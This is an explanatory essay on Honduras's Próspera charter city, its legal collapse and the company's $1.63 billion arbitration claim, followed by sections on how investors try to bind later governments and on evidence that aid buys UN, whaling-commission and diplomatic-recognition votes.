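Businesses in regulated industries can choose from several countries' rules or propose their own. Under Próspera ZEDE's *GSP Standards of Care Construction 3* (2025), for example, a construction firm can follow the ordinary rules of Roatán or accept enhanced liability for any harm it causes. A private contractor, North Bay GSP, enforces whichever option the firm chooses.

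Insurers are supposed to replace many government inspectors. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless builders more or refuse to cover them. This should work fairly well when harm appears quickly and has an obvious cause, such as a collapsed wall. It is much less reassuring for medicine. Visitors to the zone can pay $25,000 for a gene therapy that aims to delay ageing, and a patient who falls ill at home five years later would find it hard to prove the cause.

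Próspera has advertised taxes of about 1% of business revenue, 5% of wages and 2.5% of retail sales. A firm with sales of $1 million would owe about $10,000 in revenue tax whether or not it made a profit.

### How large is the zone?

Most published figures come from the promoter, which has an interest in large numbers because it is both courting investors and claiming damages.

| Measure | Promoter's figure | Where it gave the figure |
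|---|---:|---|
| Money raised | Over $166 million | 2025 pleading |
| Registered firms | Over 220 | Statement to Inside Climate News, 2024 |
| Active firms | Over 500 | Website |
| Firms at the peak | About 600 | Brimen's 2026 interview |
| Residents | Over 1,700, from 40 countries | Website |
| Jobs at the peak | About 3,500 | Brimen's 2026 interview |

None of these figures is audited. The number of firms is also a poor measure of activity on Roatán, because "e-residents" can register a business without living or working there. Many of the 500 firms may be present on the island only on paper, like shell companies in the British Virgin Islands.

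Brimen's job figure, if accurate, would be impressive for so small an area. Zolitur, a publicly run tourism free zone covering the same islands, has about 330 firms and 7,000 direct jobs, according to its director in La Prensa's *Veinte años de Zolitur en Roatán*. His figures are also self-reported, and Zolitur is twenty years old and covers far more land. Even so, they suggest that Honduras could attract employers to Roatán with tax and customs breaks, without handing over its courts.

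Outside researchers have better evidence about land. Perdomo's *ZEDE Próspera* traces more than four million square metres, or 3.1% of Roatán, that the promoter brought into the zone through companies in Honduras, Delaware and Wyoming.

### Crawfish Rock

Crawfish Rock is a fishing village of a few hundred people, most of them Black and English-speaking, on the edge of the zone. When the developers first visited, villagers thought they were planning a hotel. By September 2020 the villagers had learned about the ZEDE law, including the clause that let Honduras expropriate land to expand zones.

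The month before, Próspera had passed a resolution forbidding itself from expropriating anyone. Luisa Connor and Vanessa Cárdenas, who lead the village council, did not trust the resolution. They had some reason not to, since Próspera itself had written it and national law still allowed expropriation.

Relations quickly got worse. Brimen wanted to hold a public meeting during the pandemic, and the council asked him not to. Inside Climate News reports that he left a voice message for Cárdenas's mother, warning that the two women were violating his rights and "can end up in jail". He held the meeting anyway, and it ended in a scuffle as police arrived.

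The developer of a 14-storey tower about 300 metres from the village centre got its building permits from Próspera, not from the municipality or the national government. In 2023 the environment ministry said it had no record of issuing an environmental licence for the zone's Duna Residences project, according to Criterio.hn's *Honduras* (2023).

The village is divided. The promoter says that it has provided running water, English classes and transport to school, and that 40% of the community depends on the zone. Ariel Webster, a fisherman who does not work there, told Perdomo, "One cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar." He also told Inside Climate News that Próspera had helped people.

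### Repeal and the 2024 ruling

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law and the constitutional amendment it implemented. The law's repeal took effect, but Congress never held the second vote needed to change the constitution, so the amendment stayed in place.

On 20 September 2024, the Supreme Court went further and declared, by a majority, that both the amendment and the law were unconstitutional *ex tunc*, meaning void from the start. The PGR, the state's legal office, says every appointment CAMP made is therefore invalid, according to El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*.

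Honduras Próspera says Castro's allies had packed the court that made the ruling. This complaint may have some force, but the company relies on 2014 rulings that upheld the ZEDE system, and those also followed a political change in the court's membership. Congress had removed four judges for opposing the system's predecessor.

The company also argues that the constitution bans retroactive laws. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, replies in La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* that this ban concerns penalties such as fines and prison, and that the court can make its constitutional rulings retroactive. He thinks firms in the zone can continue operating as ordinary companies under Honduran law, with the same property rights as anyone else. But they would lose the special rules that attracted many of them.

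The judges did not order the zone to close, and two years later its firms were still operating, though the legal framework under which they had arrived was gone. Próspera warns on its website that the repeal and the ruling increase the risk of expropriation, violence, property damage, and disputes over its authority to tax and regulate.

### Próspera under President Asfura

*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) reported in September that the zones remained legally void. Investors could reasonably have expected Nasry Asfura, who became president in January 2026, to restore their legal status, because his National Party created the zones. He did bring Honduras back into ICSID, the World Bank body that administers many investor-state arbitrations.

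On 15 September 2026 Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary, swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as "civil prosecutor". The prosecutor's duties included forced collection of taxes and bringing enforcement cases to the zone's arbitration provider, according to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026). According to Lopez's *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (2026), the head of the PGR said that his office had considered talks with Próspera before the appointment. The PGR instead asked prosecutors to investigate Colindres and Hernández Franks for treason and usurping public functions.

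Próspera responded on 22 September by asking for dialogue with the PGR and other institutions. It argued that the 2024 ruling protects investments made in good faith, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

Roger Stone, a political consultant who supports the zone, claims in Stone Cold Truth's *Próspera Under Attack* that Roatán's municipality has also declared 267 of the zone's firms illegal. His column is openly partisan, so the claim needs confirmation. But the PGR's complaint alone shows that having a friendly party in power was not enough to restore Próspera's legal position. Asfura would have had to get around a Supreme Court judgment on behalf of a project his opponents had already used to win an election.

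Other promoters are still trying to obtain territory with its own laws. In July 2026, Indigenous leaders in La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras, objected to a proposed "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park", which a company called New Land had promoted without consulting them, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

### The case for the zones and against them

The promoters' best argument is that Honduras had failed to provide good government for decades and people were leaving because of it. If a company can offer reliable courts and simple rules on empty land, workers gain a new option. The law required 90% of a zone's workers to be Honduran. Long-term investors also need some assurance that the next president won't change the rules, which Romer's guarantor was meant to provide.

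Many of the critics' objections concern how the law passed. Juan Orlando Hernández, who later became president, led Congress when it removed the judges. An American court convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Honduras Próspera denies any connection to corruption, and nobody has publicly accused it of any, but it relied on a law that Congress had protected by removing judges.

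Fernando García, who led Castro's campaign against the zones, told la diaria that Próspera was a political experiment to see whether the state could be eliminated. He overstated what the law allowed, since Honduras kept control of defence, elections and foreign relations. His concern about medical research without the usual certification is more practical and harder to dismiss.

The lack of consent is probably the most serious objection. The promoter cites a 2022 poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. That is weak evidence that the other 97% approved of them, because a voter can dislike the zones and care more about jobs or crime. A plebiscite would have been much better evidence, and the exemption for thinly populated land let Próspera avoid one.

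### Who has the final say in other zones?

Honduras Próspera compares its zone with the Dubai International Financial Centre, which has its own commercial law and English-language courts. The comparison supports the idea that foreign rules can attract business, but it is a much weaker defence of private government, because Dubai's ruler created the centre and appoints its leadership.

Bhutan is building a much larger zone, Gelephu Mindfulness City, near its border with India. Like Próspera, the zone borrows foreign law, including statutes from Singapore and financial regulations from Abu Dhabi. But the king announced the project in 2023 and has the final say over it, so investors have to trust the monarchy. This concentrates their risk more than trusting a parliament would, but the monarchy doesn't change at each election.

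Nevis, the smaller island of Saint Kitts and Nevis, is closer to the Honduran model. A 2025 law allows "special sustainability zones", and the cryptocurrency investor Olivier Janssens has proposed one called Destiny on the island's south coast. The zone needs an agreement with the government, and the national constitution and criminal law would still apply in it. Critics on Nevis have raised the same fear of a state within a state.

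### What Próspera needs from Honduras every day

Próspera can write a building code, but Honduras polices the island it is on. Roatán's mayor said that a Texas outsourcing firm in the zone had no operating permit and had paid no municipal taxes. La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede* reports that, by Próspera's account, a dozen police officers then tried to force their way into the firm's building without a court order. Próspera could protest, but it had no force that could lawfully keep the police out. CriptoNoticias reports that the municipality also shut the zone's gates over 12 million lempiras (about $480,000) in taxes that it said Próspera owed.

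Customs and immigration officers have similar power over the zone. A foreign resident who lands at Roatán's airport must clear Honduran immigration before reaching Próspera. An importer can benefit from the zone's customs rules only if Honduran officers honour them when the container arrives. The promoter planned to turn a port at La Ceiba, on the mainland, into an industrial hub with $5 billion of investment over a decade. This would have made the promoter even more dependent on these officers, because a factory that exports goods can't wait weeks for customs clearance.

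The zone's documents also depend on acceptance by banks and courts outside it. A company registered in Próspera may need a bank account in Tegucigalpa, and someone who buys a flat there may want a Honduran court to recognise their title. Since the 2024 ruling, a bank or judge who follows the PGR's interpretation would have to treat a certificate signed by Próspera's technical secretary as if a private citizen had signed it.

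## Can a later government take the rights back?

A later government can nearly always take back a right that an earlier one sold, because a legislature can repeal its own laws and a court can strike them down. The buyer can then hope for compensation.

The risk that a later government will take the rights back matters more to some buyers than to others. A shipowner who dislikes a new government can change flags, but a developer who has built a port can't move it. Before construction the investor can walk away, so the government offers good terms. Once the port is built, later governments have much less reason to keep those terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Governments lose from it too, because investors who expect it will ask for a higher return or stay away.

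### How investors try to hold a government to its word

One common device is a stability agreement, a contract in which the state promises that certain laws will stay the same for an investor for a fixed period. Suppose the agreement sets a company's tax rate at 5% for twenty years, and a new Congress raises the general rate to 15%. Congress can still pass the law, but the state must either exempt the company or pay it the difference. However, if a national court hears the dispute, it may rule that the agreement was never valid.

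Investors therefore also rely on treaties, in which states promise to treat one another's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. Under international law, a state can't use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty. Most investment treaties allow investor-state arbitration, in which the investor claims damages before a private tribunal, usually of three people.

The tribunal first needs the state's written consent, often given in a treaty signed years before the dispute. Its jurisdiction also depends on who the investor is and what it invested in. If the investor then proves a breach, the tribunal sets the damages, which the investor still has to collect. An ICSID award cannot be appealed, but either side can ask for its annulment on narrow grounds, such as corruption of an arbitrator.

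### Who can bring a claim?

Only investors of certain nationalities can bring a treaty claim. Próspera's promoter and its two fellow claimants are American companies, two from Delaware and one from Texas, so they can use the free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR). A Honduran who owned neighboring land could generally sue only in the Honduran courts.

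Investors sometimes move a shell company to another country to gain the protection of its treaties. Pac Rim Cayman, the subsidiary of a Canadian mining firm, moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada and then sued El Salvador under CAFTA-DR. In 2012 the tribunal rejected the treaty claim because CAFTA-DR lets a state deny protection to a company that outsiders own and that has no substantial business in a member country, and Pac Rim did almost nothing in the United States. Not every treaty has such a clause, so investors can sometimes gain the right to sue a government by setting up a cheap shell company.

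The investment must usually be lawful too. World Duty Free, an Isle of Man company, had a contract to run shops at Kenya's two main airports. After losing control of the business, it brought an ICSID claim, and its owner said during the case that he had paid President Daniel arap Moi $2 million to get the contract. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2006 because it would not enforce a contract obtained by bribery. It seems unfair that Kenya escaped liability because its own president had taken a bribe, but the ruling gives buyers a strong reason to avoid corrupt sales.

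Honduras argues that Próspera was not set up in accordance with the zone law, and that its promoter therefore has no lawful investment. This argument is probably harder to win with than an accusation of bribery, because the government's own committee certified the zone. In *Kardassopoulos v. Georgia*, a tribunal held in 2007 that Georgia could not escape a claim by arguing that agreements its officials had approved were void under Georgian law. Honduras may face the same difficulty if it relies on its Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that the zones were void from the start.

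### Fifty years or ten?

Honduras Próspera says that Honduras broke CAFTA-DR by treating it unfairly and arbitrarily and by defeating its legitimate expectations. It adds an expropriation claim in case Honduras argues that the company's rights no longer exist. The case depends largely on how long Honduras had promised to leave those rights alone.

According to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), the company's stability agreement protects it only until 15 January 2064 or ten years after the repeal of the zone law, whichever comes first. Counting from the April 2022 repeal, the protection would end in April 2032.

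Honduras Próspera Inc. says that an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait guarantees the zone framework for fifty years. It argues that it is entitled to the same guarantee because CAFTA-DR has a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires Honduras to treat American investors at least as well as investors from other countries in like circumstances. Tribunals have often let investors borrow protections from other treaties, but some have refused, reading such clauses as banning only worse treatment in practice.

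The company also cites a most-favoured-nation clause in the zone law. But that clause refers to benefits granted in an "international trade agreement", and the Kuwaiti treaty is an investment treaty, so Honduras could reasonably argue that the clause doesn't cover it.

Honduras also denies that the stability agreement binds it. Próspera's technical secretary, the zone's own chief official, signed it for the state in March 2021. The law gave technical secretaries the power to sign such agreements, but a later government would understandably object to a promise made this way. The tribunal has not yet decided the point.

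### Did Próspera have to go to court in Honduras first?

The company asked Honduras for consultations in June 2022, sent a formal warning in September and filed its claim in December. Honduras apparently answered neither letter. It later argued that the tribunal could not hear the case because the company had never sued in Honduras.

International law traditionally required foreigners to try the local courts first. The ICSID Convention reverses this rule but lets a state restore it as a condition of its consent to arbitration. Honduras said it had done so in 1988, in the decree that approved the convention. The decree reproduced the whole convention, with a paragraph on local courts between the convention's last article and the signatures. Honduras does not seem to have notified ICSID of this condition, and nothing shows that it had raised the condition in four earlier cases.

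The tribunal nevertheless leaned towards accepting that the 1988 condition was valid. It rejected the objection in February 2025 because it held that the later treaty, CAFTA-DR, had waived the condition. Under CAFTA-DR, an investor who starts arbitration must give up the right to begin or continue local proceedings over the same measures, and Honduras could not require a company both to finish its local lawsuits and to abandon them. Most tribunals that have considered the equivalent clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement agree, although the tribunal in *Loewen v. United States* (2003) did not.

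The tribunal added that a local lawsuit would have been futile, since the Supreme Court had by then endorsed the repeal and struck down the whole framework. This reason is less convincing than the waiver, which was enough to decide the objection. The court ruled 21 months after the company filed its claim, and new judges had taken office in between. By the company's own account, earlier judges had upheld the zones three times. The tribunal replied that it should judge futility on the facts known when it decides, and that a challenge to the zone law had been pending since 2021.

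In January 2026, about three weeks before Nasry Asfura became president, Honduras tried another way to end the case early. It raised six further objections and asked the tribunal to rule on them before hearing the rest of the case. One was that the dispute concerned the country's essential security interests, and another was that Próspera was unlawfully established.

In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued on 19 March, the tribunal refused to split the case. It thought the security argument probably belonged with the merits and that it could not assess the zone's legality without examining what Honduran officials had done at the time. Honduras conceded that the other four objections would not dispose of all the claims. The tribunal did not reject any of the six objections, so Honduras can still win on them later.

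### How large is the claim?

In its original 2022 filing, the company estimated its losses at $10.775 billion, so some newspapers wrote $10.7 billion and others $10.8 billion. Mealey's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (2025) still used $10.7 billion in March 2025. In its full written case of October 2025, the company reduced its claim to $1.63 billion for its investments and $1 million for harassment and damage to its reputation, plus interest and costs.

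The October filing also includes a figure of $10.6 billion, but only as the average value of the company's business plan under four scenarios, which range from $1.4 billion to $26.4 billion. The most optimistic scenario assumes that the zone will have more than 1.6 million residents by 2049, compared with the roughly 1,700 it claims today. Without that scenario, the average would be $5.3 billion.

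The company's experts, from the consultancy BRG, used a more cautious method to reach $1.63 billion. They forecast the income the zone would have earned if Honduras had left it alone, and discounted it at 9.37% a year, because money expected in 2040 is worth less than money today. They then allowed for the chance that the project would have failed anyway:

Damages = (chance of success × value if successful) + (chance of failure × value if unsuccessful) − value today

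| Part of the project | Value if successful | Assumed chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| First phase on Roatán | $1.1 billion | 69.8% |
| Port and industrial park at La Ceiba | $297 million | 69.8% |
| Later expansion on Roatán | $1.3 billion | 48.7% |

The expansion would go ahead only if the first phase succeeded, so its chance of success is 69.8% of 69.8%, or 48.7%. The experts assume that the company could still sell its property for $354.3 million if the project failed. From the weighted total of $1.69 billion, they subtract $63.7 million, mostly the value of the property without the zone's legal status, which leaves $1.63 billion.

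The weakest number is probably the 69.8%, which is the share of American management and property companies that survive for five years, leaving out voluntary closures. Success in the first phase means building a settlement of 60,000 people on a Caribbean island, which is much harder than surviving for five years. The experts also checked the company's forecasts against places such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Shenzhen, some of the most successful cities of the past century.

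They also value the same property in two ways. The $354.3 million is based on recent appraisals, while today's value is based on what the company paid for the land and buildings, adjusted for inflation. As a result, even if the tribunal thought the project had no chance of success, the formula would give damages of about $290 million, well above the $166 million the company has raised from investors.

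The length of the stability promise also matters here. The forecast runs to 2049 and then adds a value for later years, and the expansion would not begin until 2029. If Honduras had promised stability only until 2032, most of the forecast income would fall outside the protected period.

A tribunal that distrusts profit forecasts can instead award what the investor spent. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), an American company claimed the future profits of a landfill that local authorities had stopped it from opening. The tribunal refused to estimate profits for a business that had never operated and awarded about $16.7 million, based on what Metalclad had invested. Próspera has a better case for lost profits because it has operated, but its own experts treat it as an early-stage business.

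A $1.63 billion payment would equal about 4% of Honduras's 2024 GDP of about $37 billion, or nearly a quarter of the roughly $7 billion its central government collects each year. The original claim was almost 30% of GDP, so reports that still use it greatly exaggerate the threat to the country's finances.

### Money instead of the zone

Honduras Próspera's first request is for the tribunal to restore its rights by ordering Honduras to recognise them for the whole stability period and to stop interfering. But under CAFTA-DR a tribunal can order only damages and the return of property, and the state may pay money instead of returning property. Honduras can therefore keep the zones abolished if it is willing to pay.

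An award can still help an investor get a concession back through negotiation. Tethyan Copper, a joint venture between the mining companies Barrick and Antofagasta, spent about $220 million exploring the Reko Diq copper and gold deposit in Pakistan. In 2011 the provincial government refused it a mining lease, and Pakistan's Supreme Court later declared the underlying agreement void. In 2019 an ICSID tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087 billion in damages, or about $5.9 billion with interest and costs, although the mine had never opened. Pakistan settled in 2022 by giving Barrick a half share in a revived project.

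Honduras Próspera may hope for something similar. It said in its October filing that it would "much prefer a constructive dialogue" (Mealey's, *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason' Or Pay $1.63 Billion*, 2026). But a government could probably restore a mining lease much more easily than the zones.

If a government neither pays nor settles, the investor has to find assets to seize. Every member of the ICSID Convention must treat the financial part of an award like a final judgment of its own courts. But members can still apply their ordinary rules on state immunity, which usually protect embassies, military property and central bank reserves. That mostly leaves commercial assets. Tethyan went after two hotels, in New York and Paris, that Pakistan's national airline owned through companies in the British Virgin Islands. A court in the islands appointed a receiver in 2020 but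 reversed its decision a few months later.

Honduras has few obvious commercial assets abroad, so the threat of seizure may matter less to it than how an unpaid award would affect lenders and its relations with the United States.

### Leaving ICSID and coming back

Under President Xiomara Castro, Honduras gave notice in February 2024 that it was leaving ICSID, and its membership ended on 25 August. The withdrawal did not affect Próspera's case, which ICSID had registered a year before the notice. Under the convention, a state that leaves is still bound by any consent to arbitration it has already given, because otherwise it could escape a claim by leaving once it looked likely to lose.

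The six months' notice also gave other investors time to file. InsiderPH's *Razon's ICTSI files arbitration vs Honduras as country exits investor protection treaty* (2024) reports that a Philippine port operator brought a claim in that period. Honduras also remained a party to CAFTA-DR, which lets American investors choose arbitration under United Nations rules instead. Honduras acknowledged that its objection about local courts would not have applied to a claim under those rules, so leaving ICSID protected it less than critics and supporters of the move expected.

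Honduras signed the ICSID Convention again in March 2026, under Asfura. To become a member, a state must also ratify the convention, and its membership begins 30 days after it deposits the ratification with the World Bank.

A government that rejoins ICSID can state its conditions more clearly than Honduras did in 1988. Costa Rica and Guatemala notified ICSID that investors must try local remedies first, although Guatemala's condition covers only administrative ones. A similar notice from Honduras would warn future investors, but it would probably not help against American investors, because the tribunal found a waiver in CAFTA-DR.

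### Should one government be able to bind the next?

The main argument for arbitration is that investors spend money because they believe a government's promises. In 2014 Honduras's president told the UN General Assembly that his country guaranteed political stability to investors in the zones through international treaties. It seems unfair for the state to attract money with such a promise and then keep the benefits after breaking it. Poor countries may also need this kind of commitment more than rich ones, because investors trust their courts less.

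The main argument against guaranteeing legal stability for fifty years is that voters should be able to change the law, and fifty years is more than twelve Honduran presidential terms. Honduras Próspera and the technical secretary amended the stability agreement on 18 November 2021, ten days before voters elected Castro, who opposed the zones. By then the company must have known that the policy might not last.

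Defenders of arbitration reply that Congress did repeal the law, and that the state only has to pay for the harm. This is a good answer when the award is modest. But a government that risks losing a quarter of its annual revenue may leave a bad law in place, so very large awards can bind voters almost as firmly as a ban on repeal.

The case for compensation is much stronger for money already spent than for profits expected in the 2040s. An award based on the $166 million raised would cost Honduras a little over 2% of a year's government revenue. A future Congress could repeal a law at that price, and investors would get back roughly what they had put in.

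## Can diplomatic recognition and international votes be bought?

A government that pays a small state for a vote or diplomatic recognition usually can't sue if the state changes its mind. It can only stop paying. Nauru has switched its recognition between Beijing and Taipei three times since 2002. Several studies suggest that rich governments use aid to influence votes.

Small states can sell their votes because states are legally equal. In the UN General Assembly, Nauru, with 12,000 people, has the same single vote as India, with 1.4 billion. If every government wanted $100 per citizen for its vote, Nauru's would cost $1.2 million and India's $140 billion. A buyer who needs a majority should therefore start with the smallest states. Small states have much less to sell at the IMF and the World Bank, where votes depend largely on each country's financial stake.

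### Aid to Security Council members

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and have a veto. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the American aid that developing countries received while on the council with what the same countries received in other years. In simplified form, they estimated:

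ln(aid) = b × council seat + country effect + year effect + other terms

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as one always being a closer American ally than another. The estimate of b was 0.466, which means aid was 59% higher during a council term. To see whether aid rose more when votes mattered more, the study sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council.

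| Years on the council | Change in US aid, 1946–2001 | Change in UN aid, 1960–2001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | +59% | +8% |
| Least newsworthy | −8% | −10% |
| Somewhat newsworthy | +54% | −6% |
| Most newsworthy | +169% | +53% |

Only the two figures for the most newsworthy years are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 59% average narrowly misses it, and the 8% could easily be due to chance. A typical member received an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in an important year.

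The timing of the aid suggests that a council seat causes the increase. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they can't arrange to be on the council when a war breaks out, and they must leave after two years. American aid rose in the year of a country's election, was highest in the second year of its term, and then fell back to roughly its old level. If aid had risen because the country was becoming more important in the world, it should have stayed high.

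Publicity is harder to rule out, because a newsworthy year might also draw attention to the needs of the poor countries on the council. Kuziemko and Werker also could not test whether aid changed any votes. Most resolutions pass unanimously, and sponsors who expect to lose tend not to call a vote, as happened with the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq.

International lenders also seem to favour temporary members of the UN Security Council. Using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, *Global horse trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that these members were more likely to be in an IMF programme. It also found some evidence that they faced fewer conditions. A companion study by the same researchers found that members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans.

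*Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) examines voting data from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more bilateral aid, while less friendly states that did so received IMF loans. Members that voted against the United States received neither benefit. This is better evidence that the vote matters and not just the seat, but it doesn't show how these countries would have voted without the money.

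Small states rarely sit on the UN Security Council, so most have no vote there to sell, but they can sell their votes in the elections for its seats. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win seats, though generous donors may also be popular for other reasons.

### Japan and the whaling votes

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is a much better place to look for vote-buying, because its members argue about one subject and vote publicly. A ban on commercial whaling has been in force since 1986. Japan wanted to end it, while the United States, Britain and France wanted to keep it. Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote. Mongolia and Mali, both landlocked, joined and voted with Japan.

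In *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, Dippel (2015) used voting records from 1991 to 2006 and counted a country as pro-whaling in any year it voted with Japan more than 75% of the time. He compared how aid from Japan and aid from the three anti-whaling donors changed when a country joined Japan's side. If the country were merely becoming poorer or more open to the world, aid from all four donors should have changed similarly.

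Japanese aid to countries rose only after they joined the pro-whaling side. It was about $9 per head higher a year after they joined and about $18 higher from the second year. For Dominica, which has around 70,000 people, $18 a head is roughly $1.3 million a year. Caribbean islands, including Dominica, Grenada and Antigua, account for much of the result.

Aid from the anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per head, but it had started to fall about three years before these countries joined Japan's side. Once Dippel allowed for that trend, the effect disappeared, so the fall is not good evidence that donors were punishing them. Countries that were losing Western aid may have gone looking for another donor.

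The study's main weakness is that comparing Japan with Britain doesn't rule out the possibility that a government wanted closer ties with Japan in general. Such a government could ask for a new fishing port and support whaling as part of the same policy, without either being payment for the other. Dippel's design still improves on earlier work such as Miller and Dolsak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007). When he repeated their analysis, the results did not hold once he compared each country only with itself.

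Japanese officials have always denied buying votes. Joji Morishita of the Fisheries Agency pointed out in The Japan Times' *the price of stalemate* (2007) that Japan gave aid to more than 160 countries, including opponents of whaling. This doesn't answer Dippel's finding about increases in aid after a country changed sides. Atherton Martin, Dominica's fisheries minister, resigned in 2000 over his government's position on a proposed whale sanctuary. He accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*.

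If Japan was buying votes at the International Whaling Commission, it gained little. In 2006 its side won a symbolic declaration against the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32. Ending the ban required a three-quarters majority, which Japan's side never came close to getting, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

### Buying a vote or rewarding a friend

Aid buys a vote only if the country would otherwise have voted differently. A donor that gives more to governments that already agree with it is rewarding shared views, which can look identical to vote buying in the data. Since the 1980s, American law has required aid officials to take countries' UN votes into account, so rewarding votes is official policy. But a government that votes with Washington on Iran may do so because it distrusts Iran, not because it wants aid.

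Evidence that a state changed its position is more persuasive. In 1992, its first year taking part in the whaling votes, Saint Kitts voted against Japan. From 1999 it voted with Japan. The threat of losing money can also sway votes. Kuziemko and Werker note that the United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support using force against Iraq.

A government will probably sell its vote most cheaply on a question its own citizens hardly care about. Few Mongolians, for example, have an opinion on whale quotas. A government would want far more money, or refuse to sell, if the vote concerned its own borders or its main export.

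### Beijing and Taipei

Diplomatic recognition is more valuable to sell than most votes because Beijing and Taipei compete for it. Beijing requires its partners to break relations with Taipei, so each switch moves a partner from one side to the other. A small state can therefore ask both for offers.

Solomon Islands and Kiribati switched recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in the same week in September 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Taiwan Is Losing Allies. What Should Taipei (and D.C.) Do?* (2019). Nicaragua followed in 2021, Honduras in 2023 and Nauru in 2024. Twelve governments still recognised Taiwan in late 2026. Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026) counts seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean: Belize, Guatemala, Haiti, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The others are Eswatini,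 the Holy See, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Tuvalu.

Nauru switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2002 and back to Taiwan in 2005. It switched to China again on 15 January 2024, two days after Taiwan's presidential election. Taiwanese media reported that Nauru had asked Taiwan for about $83 million to cover an expected loss of income from hosting Australia's asylum centre. That is about four-fifths of the Nauruan government's total revenue in 2017. Nauru said only that the switch was in its national interest.

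Switching recognition from Taiwan to China doesn't always bring economic gains. La Prensa's *Expectativas fallidas*, a Honduran editorial that favours Taiwan, argues that the exports and investment people expected from China never arrived. In 2025 Honduras sold $7.9 million of shrimp to Taiwan, despite the 20% tariff Taiwan imposed after Honduras cut ties, and $2.4 million to China, which charged no tariff. President Asfura promised in his campaign to consider restoring ties with Taiwan, but in July 2026 his foreign minister denied that there were any talks, according to La Prensa's *Canciller Agüero sobre Taiwán*.

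Some Paraguayan politicians and business leaders complain that relations with Taiwan have brought little economic benefit and say Paraguay should switch to China (Blanchard, *Ties with Paraguay unaffected, Taiwan says after president resigns*). President Santiago Peña, a close ally of Taiwan, lost office in November 2026 after a bank collapsed. His successor, Pedro Alliana, has since sent Taiwan a message of "firm support" (ABC Color, *Embajador paraguayo en Taiwán expresa el "firme apoyo" del presidente Alliana*, 2026).

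Beijing also uses threats. In October 2026 it imposed sanctions on ministers from Paraguay and Belize. Blanchard (2026), in *US says it opposes Chinese ‘coercion’, after Belize, Paraguay ministers sanctioned*, describes the sanctions as largely symbolic because ministers from Taiwan's allies generally don't travel to China.

Taiwan's allies mainly speak for it in international bodies it can't join. In September 2026, the UN ambassadors of five allies wrote to the secretary-general asking for Taiwan's inclusion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026). Taiwan remains outside the UN, and its informal ties with larger countries matter more to it than its allies' support. Informal ties can fail too. Papua New Guinea, which recognises Beijing, announced in July 2026 that it was closing Taipei's representative office there, according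 to AsiaOne's *China suppressing Taiwan 'everywhere', vice president says of PNG pressure* (2026).

### Abkhazia and South Ossetia

A state can pay for another territory's recognition. Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russia recognised them in August 2008 after a short war with Georgia. Russia then looked for other governments to do the same, and Nauru recognised both in December 2009. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that Nauru had asked Russia for $50 million for development projects, or about $5,000 for each resident. It is unclear how much Russia paid.

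Only a handful of UN members followed Russia in recognising Abkhazia. Two other Pacific states, Vanuatu and Tuvalu, did so but later reversed their decisions. Small states that sell recognition can withdraw it when Georgia or its allies make a better offer.

Nauru's recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia let Russia claim that it was not alone, and it gave the two territories another government that would sign agreements with them. It did not get them into the UN or make most countries accept their passports. Both still depend on Russia for money and military protection, so Russia's recognition matters far more to them than Nauru's.

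### What has a private buyer obtained?

Almost all known buyers of votes and recognition are states. Private buyers have obtained smaller things, such as diplomatic posts and official support for a project.

Under the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), the holder of a diplomatic passport is immune from prosecution only if the host country accepts them as a diplomat. In 2018 the former tennis champion Boris Becker claimed immunity in a British bankruptcy case by saying he was an attaché of the Central African Republic. The country's foreign ministry said his passport was fake, and he later dropped the claim.

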